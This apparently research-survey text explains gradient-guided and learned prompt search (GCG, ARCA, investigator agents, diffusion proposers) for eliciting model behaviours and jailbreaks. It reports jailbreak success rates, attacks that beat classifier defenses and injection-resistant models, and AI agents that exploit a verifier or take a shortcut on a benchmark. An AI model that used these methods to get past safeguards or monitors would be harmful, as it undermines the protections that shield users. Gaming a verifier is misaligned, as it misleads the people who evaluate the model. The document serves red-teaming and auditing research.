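Of the three swaps that lower the loss, the one with the best estimate lowers it the least. Its estimated loss of −21 is impossible, because a negative loss would require a probability above 1. Each estimate in this example is too low by the square of the distance moved, which is 25 for a move of 5 and 9 for a move of 3.

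A searcher who trusted the estimates would choose (2, 5), which gives "yes" a probability of only 2%. Running the model on the three promising prompts shows that (5, 0) is best, because it makes "yes" certain.

### One step of the algorithm

GCG starts from an arbitrary prompt and repeats the steps below. The numbers are the defaults in Zou and colleagues' experiments, which used prompts with 20 adjustable tokens.

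1. Run the model forward and backward on the current prompt to get the gradient at all 20 positions.
2. For each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the lowest $g\cdot e_b$. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random, each time choosing a position and then a token from its shortlist.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 resulting prompts to get its exact loss.
5. Keep the prompt with the lowest loss.

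Zou and colleagues ran 500 of these steps, which took 500 gradient computations and 500 × 512 = 256,000 exact evaluations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens, so a full run tests roughly one in $4\times10^{88}$ of them.

The gradient also saves many evaluations. Testing every single-token swap at every step would take 500 million evaluations over 500 steps, about 2,000 times as many as GCG uses. GCG's entire run takes a quarter as many evaluations as testing all the swaps for one prompt.

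### From changing letters to changing prompts

HotFlip made small edits to news items so that a classifier would assign them to the wrong topic. In one example, changing one letter moved an item about the South African township of Soweto from world news to science and technology. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose the edits directly from the estimates and worked on several partly edited texts at once. For a 200-character text and an alphabet of 70, making ten edits while keeping ten partly edited texts takes about 100 forward and 100 backward passes, while testing every possible edit would take about 1.4 million forward passes.

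Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, added the exact test. Their method picks one position in the prompt, shortlists tokens for it, and runs the model with each one in place. They wanted to measure what language models already know, since a prompt that brings out an ability proves that the ability is there. For judging whether film reviews are positive, their search found a prompt that gave RoBERTa 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for a prompt they wrote by hand.

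Jones and colleagues' method, ARCA, can search for a prompt and an output together, for example a French prompt with an English continuation. When a token in the output changes, the first-order estimate includes the effect on the probability of later tokens but omits how probable the new token is given the text before it. For the last output token, the gradient is zero because no tokens follow it. ARCA calculates the omitted probability exactly, since a single forward pass already gives the probability of every possible token at that position. In the French-to-English task, ARCA found some solutions and AutoPrompt found none.

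ARCA also averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens, because an estimate based only on the current token is less accurate for tokens farther from it. Tasks with a fixed output isolate the effect of this averaging, because the exact calculation doesn't change the ranking in those tasks. When the output was the name of a US senator, ARCA found a prompt for GPT-2 in 72% of attempts and AutoPrompt in 58%.

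Even after averaging, the estimate is still a linear function of the embedding, so in the toy model the best-scoring token is always 0 or 5, never 2, which lies between them. A shortlist of several tokens can still include 2.

GCG modifies AutoPrompt to consider swaps at every position instead of choosing one position first. Zou and colleagues found that, with the same number of evaluations per step, this change raised the success rate for exact target strings from 25% to 88% on the chat model Vicuna-7B. This may be because AutoPrompt can choose a position where no single swap produces the target. In the toy model, if AutoPrompt picks the second position of (2, 0), the best it can do is (2, 2), which does not produce "yes". GCG can compare swaps at both positions and choose (5, 0).

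### How much does the gradient contribute?

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, trained a linear model to predict GCG's gradient from the language model's internal activations partway through a forward pass, which makes the backward pass unnecessary. They left the loss, the exact evaluations and the rule for choosing a swap unchanged. On Qwen2.5-3B, the search succeeded on 51% of a set of test requests with predicted gradients and 49% with real ones. Across the models tested, it ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast with predicted gradients.

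The same team also used predicted gradients to adjust embeddings directly, with no exact test to filter out bad moves. After ten steps on Qwen2.5-3B, the success rate was 19%, compared with 72% for real gradients. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that the errors build up from step to step. In token search, a bad suggestion wastes only one evaluation, as long as the batch also contains a good suggestion.

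This doesn't show that any shortlist would work. As a control, Ciosek and colleagues tried random tokens without search, which succeeded on only 6% of the requests. A more informative control would choose the swaps at random but keep the exact evaluations, since that would isolate what the gradient adds.

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) come closer to isolating it. They searched for prompts that strongly activate a chosen direction inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. A direction often corresponds to a recognizable feature of the text, such as a description of magnets. They recorded which token swaps improved the prompt and how those swaps had ranked by gradient.

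Within a shortlist of 1,024 tokens, improvements were spread almost evenly across the ranks, although the largest were concentrated near the top. Among tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common at better ranks. So the gradient helps narrow the vocabulary to a shortlist, but is little help in choosing the best token from it. It also consistently underestimated some helpful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

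Cardoso and colleagues compared GCG with a gradient-free search that builds a prompt by adding tokens to which the model gives a high probability. GCG found the stronger prompt for 56% of 486 directions. The gradient-free search did better on directions in the model's last layers, so the two methods tended to fail on different targets.

### Where the search can get stuck

A prompt is a local optimum under single swaps if no single-token change lowers the loss. In the toy model, (2, 2) is a local optimum with a loss of 1. Replacing either token gives a sum of 2 or 7, and so a loss of 9 or 4. Reaching (5, 0) from (2, 2) requires changing both tokens.

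A search that accepts only improvements would stay at (2, 2). GCG as Zou and colleagues describe it can leave, because step 5 keeps the best of the tested prompts even if the previous prompt was better. If it shortlists one token per position and tests both swaps, it moves to (5, 2) or (2, 5), where the loss is 4, and reaches a solution in the next iteration. But accepting a worse prompt is not guaranteed to lead to a better one.

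GCG doesn't guarantee a local optimum either. A helpful swap may be missing from the shortlists, and each step tests at most a tenth of the swaps on them. Confirming that a 20-token prompt is a local optimum would require testing all million single-token swaps.

Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, measured how far from the best prompt such a search can end up. They trained small transformers on sequences of zeros and ones, then looked for six-digit prompts that brought the model's predictions close to a target. There are only 64 such prompts, so they could rank them all exactly. Their version of GCG stops when no tested swap improves the prompt.

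For a model trained on flips of coins with unknown biases, GCG found the best prompt every time. For a model trained on sequences in which each digit depends on the one before, the prompts GCG found had an average rank between about 5 and 16, depending on the target. Baker and colleagues' method, which works out what the model has learned about such sequences and derives a prompt from that, usually ranked between 1 and 3.

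The difference between the two models probably arises because the order of the digits matters in only one of them. For the coin model, only the number of ones matters, so the search can approach the best prompt one flip at a time. In the other model, changing a digit in the middle affects two transitions, so an improvement may require two flips at once. Some runs may also have stopped before reaching a local optimum, because this version tests a flip only if the gradient favors it.

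GCG's results also depend on its random choice of swaps. When Cardoso and colleagues ran it several times from the same starting prompt, the median gap between the strongest and weakest runs was 20% of the highest activation they had recorded from ordinary text.

Other search methods accept worse prompts on purpose. *Reheated Gradient-based Discrete Sampling for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) explains why this can be necessary with an example where only whole numbers are allowed but the gradient leads toward 2.5, so the search alternates between 2 and 3 and never explores anything else. *BayesPO* (2026) runs several searches in parallel at different temperatures, where a higher temperature makes a search more likely to accept a worse prompt. Ignoring a correction for how the search proposes swaps, a swap that raises the loss by 2 has a 14% chance of acceptance at temperature 1 and a 61%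 chance at temperature 4. The searches sometimes exchange prompts, so a low-temperature search can refine a prompt that a high-temperature one found. With unlimited time, a random search like this would eventually reach the best prompt, as would trying every prompt.

All of these methods work only if the loss differs between wrong prompts, so they fail on model B, the toy model with the hidden ten-token secret. In the modified version, each correct token makes "yes" slightly more probable, so the secret is the only local optimum.

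## What does the success of gradient-guided search show?

A full run of GCG tests about 256,000 prompts out of some $10^{94}$ and often finds one that works. Whether this shows that eliciting prompts are usually easy to find depends on how one counts the failed runs, since a run can fail either because no eliciting prompt exists or because the search missed it.

### Cases with a known solution

Shortly before GCG appeared, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found a way to separate these explanations in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*. They tested search methods on targets that at least one prompt was known to elicit, so any failure had to come from the search.

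They built each of these cases from a known solution. They took a snippet of Wikipedia, put random tokens in front of it, and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next, up to a million times per snippet. GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack", for instance, but if the text before "Barack" is "The first name [", it will probably close the bracket instead. They chose a rare output like this, seen about once in a million tries, as the target. The search then had to find tokens that produce that output when placed before the snippet.

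Carlini and colleagues tried ARCA and an older method called GBDA, which keeps a probability for every token at every position and adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent. Each case allowed the search 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, and they also tried giving it more. The methods solved these shares of the cases:

| Tokens available to the search | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same number as in the brute-force search | 11.1% | 3.1% |
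| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

These are poor results for targets with so many solutions. At a density of one in a million, about 2,500 two-token prompts and about $10^{88}$ 20-token prompts work. Random guessing with as many tries as a full GCG run would solve about 23% of the cases. ARCA probably tested far fewer prompts than a full GCG run, since it always stopped within a minute in Jones and colleagues' own experiments. The true densities may also be below one in a million, because an output that appears once in a million random tries may have appeared by luck.

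The search was difficult partly because it could only change tokens before the snippet, so their influence had to compete with that of fixed text closer to the output. Carlini and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used ARCA to try to make Meta's LLaMA produce offensive words. ARCA succeeded 61% of the time with 30 adjustable tokens after the user's question, but only 2% of the time with the same number before it.

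The team had no such trouble with images. They ran gradient descent on the pixels for at most 500 steps in three open-source systems that feed images to a language model, and produced the target in every case. They conjectured that a better token search would do the same for models that only read text.

The failures on solvable cases were a much better reason for doubt than the success with images, which shows only that some vectors work. Those failures showed that the existing searches could not have distinguished a robust model from a vulnerable one, so nobody had grounds to call the text-only models robust.

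GCG's results confirmed the conjecture within weeks. On the chat model Vicuna, ARCA had succeeded in at most 8% of cases, while GCG produced the exact target string in 88%. Zou and colleagues tested GCG on a different task, though, and it was probably easier, since even the older AutoPrompt reached 25% on it. No one seems to have published a test of GCG or any later method on the brute-force cases.

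### The same lesson with newer methods

The closest recent equivalent is an experiment in *Claudini* (2026), in which AI agents repeatedly rewrote published search algorithms and tested the results. The task was to find a 15-token prompt that makes a model output ten random tokens. Solutions should exist, because 15 tokens leave room for the target itself and a short instruction to repeat it. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the searches ended with these average losses on targets that the agents had not seen:

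| Search method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Strongest published method, default settings | 4.02 |
| The same method after automatic tuning | 2.45 |
| Best method written by a Claude agent | 0.26 |
| Search that starts from the target itself | 0.04 |

The last row comes from an agent running on GPT-5.5, which wrote the target into the starting prompt. The experimenters excluded this as a shortcut, but it confirms that good solutions exist. The computing budget allowed roughly 300,000 runs of a model this size, about as many as GCG makes by default. Since the budget was fixed, the drop from 4.02 to 0.26 must come from the algorithm. Someone who had tried only the published methods could easily have concluded that the model resists such targets.

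The agents achieved this with few new ideas. They mostly combined parts of existing methods and tuned the settings. An agent that started with only GCG and internet access did much worse.

### Measured reachable sets

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) used token search to estimate how many of a model's possible outputs a prompt can produce. Each trial started with a fixed piece of Wikipedia text and a target for the next token. The search could put up to ten tokens in front of the text, and it succeeded if greedy decoding then picked the target. It built prompts of up to three tokens one token at a time, working backward from the text, and used GCG for longer prompts.

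| Target for Falcon-7b | Share reached |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | 97.2% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model finds likeliest | 89.4% |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary | 46.4% |

The search also found prompts that produced the true next token in over 97% of cases on each of the two other models, and prompts that produced one of the 75 likeliest tokens in at least 85% of cases on all three. The true next token is an easy target because the model would sometimes have picked it without help. The 75 likeliest tokens are a harder test, but they are only about the top 0.1% of Falcon's vocabulary.

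All of these figures are lower bounds on the size of the reachable set. Running the prompt confirms a success, but a failure is ambiguous because Bhargava and colleagues had no brute-force solutions to compare with. Some of the missing 54% in the last row may be tokens that no prompt can elicit, for example because their vectors lie between those of other tokens. Others may have prompts that the search missed.

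Among the random targets the search reached, prompt length hardly depended on how unlikely the target had been. Adding a few tokens sometimes turned one of the model's least likely outputs into its most likely one. So a prompt can sometimes elicit an output even if its original probability was very low.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit from the other side, for a single attention layer. Take the layer's output at some position when it sees only the fixed text, and remove the part that points in the direction of the target vector. What remains is an error that the added tokens must cancel. If k is the number of added tokens, the target is unreachable whenever

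$$\text{length of the error} > k\gamma$$

where γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum length of the added vectors. Doubling the number of added tokens doubles the error that they might be able to cancel. This rules out some outputs of one layer, but it doesn't identify any token that a whole model cannot produce.

Single tokens are also the shortest possible targets. Falcon has about 65,000 of them, while a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about $10^{33}$ different seven-token sentences. The success rate on single tokens is therefore weak evidence of how often the search would succeed on sentences.

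### The case that elicitation is usually easy

The random ten-token targets provide the best argument. Under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to one output, so the solution densities of the roughly $10^{47}$ possible ten-token outputs add up to at most 1. Their average density is therefore at most about $10^{-47}$, as low as the density for model B's hidden secret, and blind guessing would almost never succeed.

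Yet the best searches in *Claudini* brought the loss close to zero, even for meaningless targets that the model had no reason to favor. The loss must have rewarded partial progress enough to guide the search, because an abundance of solutions can't explain this result.

The agent-written methods also worked on another task. Agents developed them on random targets and three models with about seven billion parameters. The experimenters then ran them with the target "Hacked" on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to ignore instructions planted in the documents it reads. The best of them succeeded on all test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned method from the literature.

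A search is also easier if many different prompts would work. Melamed and colleagues found gibberish that imitates ordinary instructions, and *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) gives examples in which GCG found meaningless text that made a passage's continuation more likely than the real opening did. In one example, the loss was 17.2 with the real opening and 13.0 with the meaningless text, both so high that the model would be unlikely to write that continuation in either case. Such examples show that the natural prompt is often not the best one, but not that working prompts are common.

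### Reasons not to generalize

A model can copy a random target from its prompt, which weakens the argument from random targets. *FLRT* (2024) reports that searches for a fixed output often rediscovered prompts that state part of that output, which encourages the model to repeat it. Copying gives the search partial credit, because each correct token in the prompt can make the target a little more probable, much as in the modified version of model B.

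The random-target searches may therefore have measured mainly how readily a model copies. Jones and colleagues prevented this by banning tokens shared between the prompt and the target, but the searches in *Claudini* did not. A target behavior like "makes a subtle error in a proof" can't be spelled out token by token in the prompt, and it's unclear whether its loss would guide the search as well.

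The choice of target also affects how hard the search is. For one request that Llama-3-8B normally refuses, *FLRT* gives the probability that the answer begins with "Here" as $4\times10^{-6}$, and with "Sure" as $8\times10^{-15}$. Both words would start a cooperative answer, but "Here" is 500 million times as probable, so the search for a target beginning with "Here" is likely to take much less effort.

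*Progressive Cramming* (2026) measured this effect for soft prompts. It optimized vectors to make a model reproduce a given text and counted the steps needed as the text got longer. Predictable stretches took nearly no steps, and most of the steps went to tokens that were improbable under the model. The rank correlation between improbability and number of steps was about 0.5, so improbability is a useful guide to difficulty but leaves a lot unexplained. If hard prompts behave similarly, experiments on outputs that are already fairly likely will make elicitation look easier than it is in general.

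Published success rates are also less reliable than they look. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists five reported rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B with the same set of requests: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. Different settings, search budgets and definitions of success probably explain most of the variation. The paper suggests that randomness in the search is the likely cause, but if each team tried 100 requests, chance alone would rarely move the rate by more than about ten points.

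The way success is defined can inflate the reported success rate. A common shortcut is to check only whether the output begins like a cooperative answer. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that such checks consistently gave higher success rates than having another model judge the whole answer. One reason may be that strongly trained models can still refuse after a forced opening, as *FLRT* describes.

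A success rate also depends on which targets it counts. Jones and colleagues plot one rate over all targets and another over only those that at least one run of any method solved. The second rate is a fair way to compare methods, but it can't show how often targets are hard, because it leaves out every target that no method solved. The published literature can leave out hard targets in the same way, since a search that finds nothing seldom leads to a publication.

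Even a flawless success gives only an upper bound on the computation needed to find a prompt for that model and target, and the bound can be quite high. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) took models trained never to write the word "purple" and searched for prompts that would make them write it. A search took 12 hours on average on one A100, a data-center GPU. As the models received more training against the word, the search needed longer prompts, more steps and sometimes a starting prompt written by hand. For models also trained to resist prompts found by GCG, the search used prompts of 100 to 300 tokens, compared with 20 in Zou and colleagues' default setup.

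These successes suggest that when a model can copy the output or already assigns it a fairly high probability, and the searcher has the weights, the loss usually gives enough partial credit to find a prompt with a moderate amount of compute. This is an empirical regularity, like the good performance of SAT solvers on formulas from chip design. It gives no reason to expect partial credit where someone has deliberately removed it, as with a cryptographic trigger. For rare behaviors that arise in ordinary training and can't be copied from the prompt, there is little evidence either way.

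### What search budgets suggest about the loss landscape

Work from 2026 suggests that several short searches use a budget better than one long search. If we picture each prompt as a location in a landscape and its loss as the height there, this result suggests that the landscape is not a single smooth valley, where one long descent would work best.

Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, kept GCG's way of choosing swaps but split its 500 steps across several searches. They ran ten separate searches of 30 steps each, then continued the four most promising prompts for another 50 steps each. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this raised the success rate from 43.7% to 78.7%. Part of the gain came from a change in how they picked the prompts. But when they varied the number of starting runs and kept the total at 500 steps, several runs consistently did better than one, and ten was often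 the best number. With more than ten, the gains could shrink, perhaps because too few steps remained to improve the selected prompts.

There are two reasons for some caution about these figures. According to a caption in the appendix, the standard deviations in one table are placeholders. The paper also reports that the new schedule takes less than half as long as the old one for the same number of steps, which is odd unless some runs took place in parallel.

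Still, other results support the same conclusion. The attack in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) used unmodified GCG but started it from prompts found by searching on earlier saved versions of the same model. It succeeded 88% of the time against a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to resist planted instructions, far more often than GCG with other starting prompts. Successful prompts therefore existed, but GCG seldom found them from ordinary starting points.

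The agents in *Claudini* also ran into local optima. When tuning stopped helping, they added rules that randomly replace some tokens after a search stalls. These rules contributed to the best method on one task, but the best method on random targets didn't use them. That method was derived from an algorithm that starts with a mixture of tokens at each position and gradually forces it toward a single token. It may have worked so well because a mixture can move between prompts without passing through the worse ones that a search by single-token swaps would have to go through.

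These experiments suggest that the search landscape has many valleys, some much deeper than others, and that early random choices decide which one a search ends up in. Good valleys seem common enough for a handful of starts to find one. But all of the experiments used targets on which at least some searches make progress, so they can't show what the landscape looks like around a target that no search has reached.

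### Has the search become more expensive?

For the most advanced commercial models, the best public figures on the effort needed to find a jailbreak come from people who test safeguards, often by hand, rather than from gradient-guided search. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that makes a model comply with requests it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of such requests.

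The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first and more than seven hours on the second. The expert could use a publicly known weakness on the first system but needed a new technique for the second. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

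The comparison covers only two systems in one heavily defended category, so it doesn't establish a general trend. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) gives jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He also says open-weight models are 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The earlier test took seven hours but involved a different kind of request, so the similar times don't show that progress has stalled.

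Greater capability does not seem to make models more resistant to jailbreaks. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to a set of jailbreaks, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation. The institute attributes the improvement mostly to companies' efforts on defenses, some of which are separate programs that monitor the model's inputs and outputs. The extra hours may therefore have gone into getting past the monitors, and the underlying model may be no harder to prompt.

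The number of hours experts need also depends on their methods. Human testers fully succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a defense of this kind, only once in more than 3,700 hours. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated search that defeated the defense using only information about whether it blocked each input. An estimate of search effort in human hours can therefore become outdated even if the system doesn't change.

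For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI combined known techniques automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. It estimated that an attacker would pay $58 to find a universal jailbreak this way for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one for either would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. That figure applies to one toolkit of publicly known techniques. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, published by AI Frontiers, reports that a jailbreak has since elicited help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

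## Can a trained model learn to find eliciting prompts?

A full GCG run evaluates about 256,000 prompts for one target, and the next target needs a new run. Amortized search moves most of this work into training a model that takes a desired output and proposes prompts for it. The model is trained once, and each new target then requires only generating and testing a few prompts. If the training takes as much compute as 1,000 separate searches, amortized search starts to save compute after about 1,000 targets.

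### Running a language model backward

A language model computes p(y | x), the probability of an output y given a prompt x. A proposer needs the reverse, p(x | y). Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{p(x)\,p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

Here p(x) is the prior, the probability of the prompt before anyone specifies an output. Since p(y) is the same for every prompt, an ideal proposer suggests each prompt in proportion to p(x) times p(y | x).

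If the prior comes from ordinary text, it strongly favors fluent prompts. Suppose the target is "over the lazy dog". The prompt "The quick brown fox jumps" has a prior of $10^{-12}$ and works half the time, while a string of random tokens has a prior of $10^{-45}$ and always works. Multiplying each prior by its success rate gives $5\times10^{-13}$ and $10^{-45}$. Even if $10^{30}$ such strings worked, the proposer would produce the fluent prompt 500 times as often as all of them combined.

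One way to sample from this ideal is rejection sampling, which draws prompts from the prior and keeps those that produce y. This takes about 1/p(y) draws per success, which is impractical when y is rare. But a rejected prompt is still a valid sample from the ideal proposer for the output it did produce. A model can learn from many such pairs to predict the prompt from the output.

### Investigator agents

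In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained proposers this way and called them investigators. In most of their experiments, the investigator and the target both started from Llama-3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

The first training stage is supervised fine-tuning on pairs like those above. In one experiment, the target continued a million passages of web text, and the investigator learned to reproduce each passage from its continuation. The prompts it proposed were on the right topic but often did not make the desired output likely.

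The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The investigator proposes several prompts for an output, and the better prompt in each pair is the one that makes the output more probable. This training makes the prompts more effective but tends to make them all use the same strategy. For a passage about red pandas, the investigator learned to put most of the passage into the prompt so that the target would repeat it.

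The third stage repeats DPO several times and penalizes prompts that earlier rounds would have proposed. For the red panda passage, a prompt from one later round listed facts such as the animal's size and weight, and a prompt from another was the opening of a news report. Li and colleagues call this stage Frank–Wolfe, after the optimization method it follows. The final investigator is a mixture of the models from these rounds.

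All three stages approximate one objective, which rewards effective, varied and fluent prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(y\mid x)]+\beta_1\,\mathbb{E}[-\log r(x\mid y)]+\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}[\log p(x)]$$

The averages are over prompts x that the investigator proposes, each with probability r(x | y). If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the sum equals log p(y) minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the investigator's proposals and the ideal ones, so it is highest when the investigator follows Bayes' rule exactly. In the web text experiment, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1, which gives effectiveness more weight than Bayes' rule would.

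They tested the stages on 4,096 outputs that the target had produced from known prompts. The scores are log-probabilities, so closer to zero is better:

| Training | Average proposal | Best proposal | Diversity (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
| One round of DPO | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| Mixture of four rounds | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

The mixture's proposals are worse on average than those from one round of DPO, but its best proposal is better. Someone who can test every proposal needs only one that works, so they can accept a lower average quality in exchange for more variety.

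For each of 574 sentences that a model should not say, the investigator could propose 25 prompts. It succeeded on 2.6% of the sentences after supervised fine-tuning and 98.8% after DPO. Li and colleagues also list a 57% success rate for GCG, but they note that it is not directly comparable because it comes from Llama 2 and a different selection of test cases. The two methods also require different kinds of work, since the 25 test runs per sentence don't include training the investigator.

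The example prompts shown for this test contain the target sentence and tell the model to repeat it. A person could have written such a template, so the result is better evidence that the target model readily copies text than that the investigator can solve hard searches. The prompts' success also depended on the target model. They produced only 9% to 12% of the sentences on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

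### Targets described in words

An investigator can also work from a rubric, which consists of a question about the output and the desired answer. For example, the question might be whether a response supports the claim that matadors wave red capes because the color angers bulls. A second language model, the verifier, reads the response and gives the probability that the answer is yes.

Li and colleagues split this task in two. One model writes a response that would satisfy the rubric, and the investigator then proposes prompts to elicit that response. On a test with known solutions, this method scored −0.70, slightly better than the original prompts at −0.77. Training the investigator directly on the verifier's score gave −1.13, no better than supervised fine-tuning alone. A specific response probably gives better guidance because its probability changes with every change to the prompt,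 even when the target is far from satisfying the rubric.

On 3,600 rubrics based on common misconceptions, the full method succeeded on 85% with 25 proposals per rubric, and on 93% with 75 proposals from three rounds. But supervised fine-tuning alone reached 82%, so these errors were easy to elicit. Some of the successes are debatable. In one, the prompt is a first-person story about turning into a vampire, and the target model plays along. The response counts as supporting the claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires, but it is weak evidence that the model would mislead someone who asked sincerely. Li and colleagues acknowledge that investigator models sometimes exploit weaknesses in the verifier.

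Rare behaviors cause another difficulty. If a prompt elicits a behavior once in a million responses, a few hundred samples will almost certainly contain no example, and the investigator learns nothing from them. Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes a remedy from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. A separate model writes responses, which make it possible to calculate a lower bound on how strongly a prompt elicits the behavior. In a simplified form, if q is a distribution over responses that all show the behavior, then

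$$\log P(\text{behavior}\mid x)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log p(y\mid x)-\log q(y)\big]$$

The right-hand side can be computed without the target producing the behavior, because the target assigns a probability to any text. A prompt can therefore be rewarded for raising the behavior's probability from one in a billion to one in a million. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce used this method on open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3, and found previously unknown behaviors that ordinary-seeming prompts trigger. Schwettmann cautions that such a search doesn't show how likely these situations are in real use.

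### Conversations with several turns

Some behaviors appear only after a user and a model have exchanged messages. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, the proposer, to write the user's messages to a target model. The proposer sees the target's replies and receives a reward when the behavior appears. In one task, the target has correctly answered a factual question, such as who won a tennis tournament, and the proposer must get it to admit to a mistake it did not make.

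With a few thousand queries per task, the method reached average success rates of 45% for false admissions, 19% for forgetting a user's stated preferences and 77% for the set of 574 forbidden sentences. These averages are somewhat flattering because they include only the better of two versions of the method for each target model, one that writes a single message and one that writes two. On the preference task, fixed conversations from an existing benchmark did better, averaging 25%, although there were only 20 cases. On false admissions, however, the fixed tests found almost no failures in newer models.

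In this experiment, reinforcement learning produced a separate proposer for each behavior, so training was amortized only over different instances of that behavior. This can work well. On one target, proposers trained on a single question still succeeded on an average of about 30% of the whole question set. But they tended to settle on a single pattern, such as prompts claiming that the target had just contradicted itself.

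Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a proposer for each target on 140,000 of that target's conversations and used it for all three tasks. It succeeded about 10% of the time on false admissions and never on forgotten preferences. They suggest that this approach could become more efficient with over 100 behaviors, because the same conversations would be used for all of them.

### How many proposals are enough?

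If each proposal succeeds independently with probability a, then the chance that at least one of N proposals succeeds is

$$1-(1-a)^N$$

For a = 0.01 and N = 300, this is $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. With the same 300 proposals, the chance is 26% if a is 0.001 and 0.03% if a is one in a million.

This is the earlier rule for blind sampling, where a is the solution density under the proposer's output distribution. Training a proposer makes existing eliciting prompts come up more often, but it doesn't create new ones.

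The formula applies to one target at a time. Suppose a is 0.02 for half of the targets and zero for the other half. The average is still 0.01, but 300 proposals will solve only about half of the targets, and more proposals will hardly help. This can easily happen when a proposer always uses the same trick.

Nobody knows in advance the probability a that a proposed prompt will elicit the behavior. If 300 proposals fail, a could be zero, but it could also be 0.001, since 300 proposals in a row would then all fail 74% of the time.

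### Proposers that never see the target

A proposer doesn't have to learn from its target model. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses diffusion language models, which start from noise or blank text and refine all positions together instead of writing from left to right. These models have learned which prompts and responses occur together, so they can keep a desired response fixed and fill in a prompt that would plausibly come before it. They need no further training, and the same proposals can be used on many targets.

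*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* explains the transfer between models by their similar training data. If the diffusion model and the target both stay close to the same distribution of text, then a is roughly the fraction of prompts preceding that response in the distribution that elicit the behavior. On a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist attacks, the method succeeded on 88% of test requests, and none of the five other methods exceeded 2%. So the similarity can survive safety training. There is no reason to expect similarity for a behavior that depends on something only the target has learned, such as the secret in model B.

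A model can also learn from the results of earlier searches. In *SALSA*, Rajput, Subramanyam and colleagues (2026) collected 1,686 token strings that GCG had found against three small models. Each string worked when added to the end of a request. They trained a variational autoencoder on these strings, which is a network that compresses examples into a few numbers and learns to generate similar ones. It produces a new string in 0.04 seconds, not counting the GCG runs that supplied the training data.

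Rajput and colleagues use a bound to give an intuition for why this works. The average success rates of the generated strings and the training strings differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of strings. If the training strings work 60% of the time and the distance is 0.1, the generated strings work at least 50% of the time.

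But the distance is at least as large as the share of generated strings that are new. If all of them are new, the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The guarantee is therefore strong only for a generator that mostly repeats its training data. Evidence that new strings work has to come from experiments, where the method succeeded on 45% of test requests to GPT-4o, more than twice the rate of the best alternative with the same number of samples.

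These proposers all depend on their training data. The investigator trained only on ordinary conversations produced 2.6% of the forbidden sentences, and reinforcement learning improved on this only because some early proposals were already better than others. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar kind of failure can't assume this will be true, which is one reason researchers also test auditing tools on models with deliberately hidden behaviors.

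### Recovering the prompt that someone used

"Inverting" a language model can also mean recovering the exact prompt that someone gave it, which is a different problem. The gibberish prompts that Melamed and colleagues found have the same effect as the originals, so they would count as successes for elicitation but as failures for recovery.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that standard transformers with random starting weights are injective with probability one, meaning that any two different prompts lead to different final vectors. Training by gradient descent preserves this property, so the final vector almost always contains the information needed to recover the prompt.

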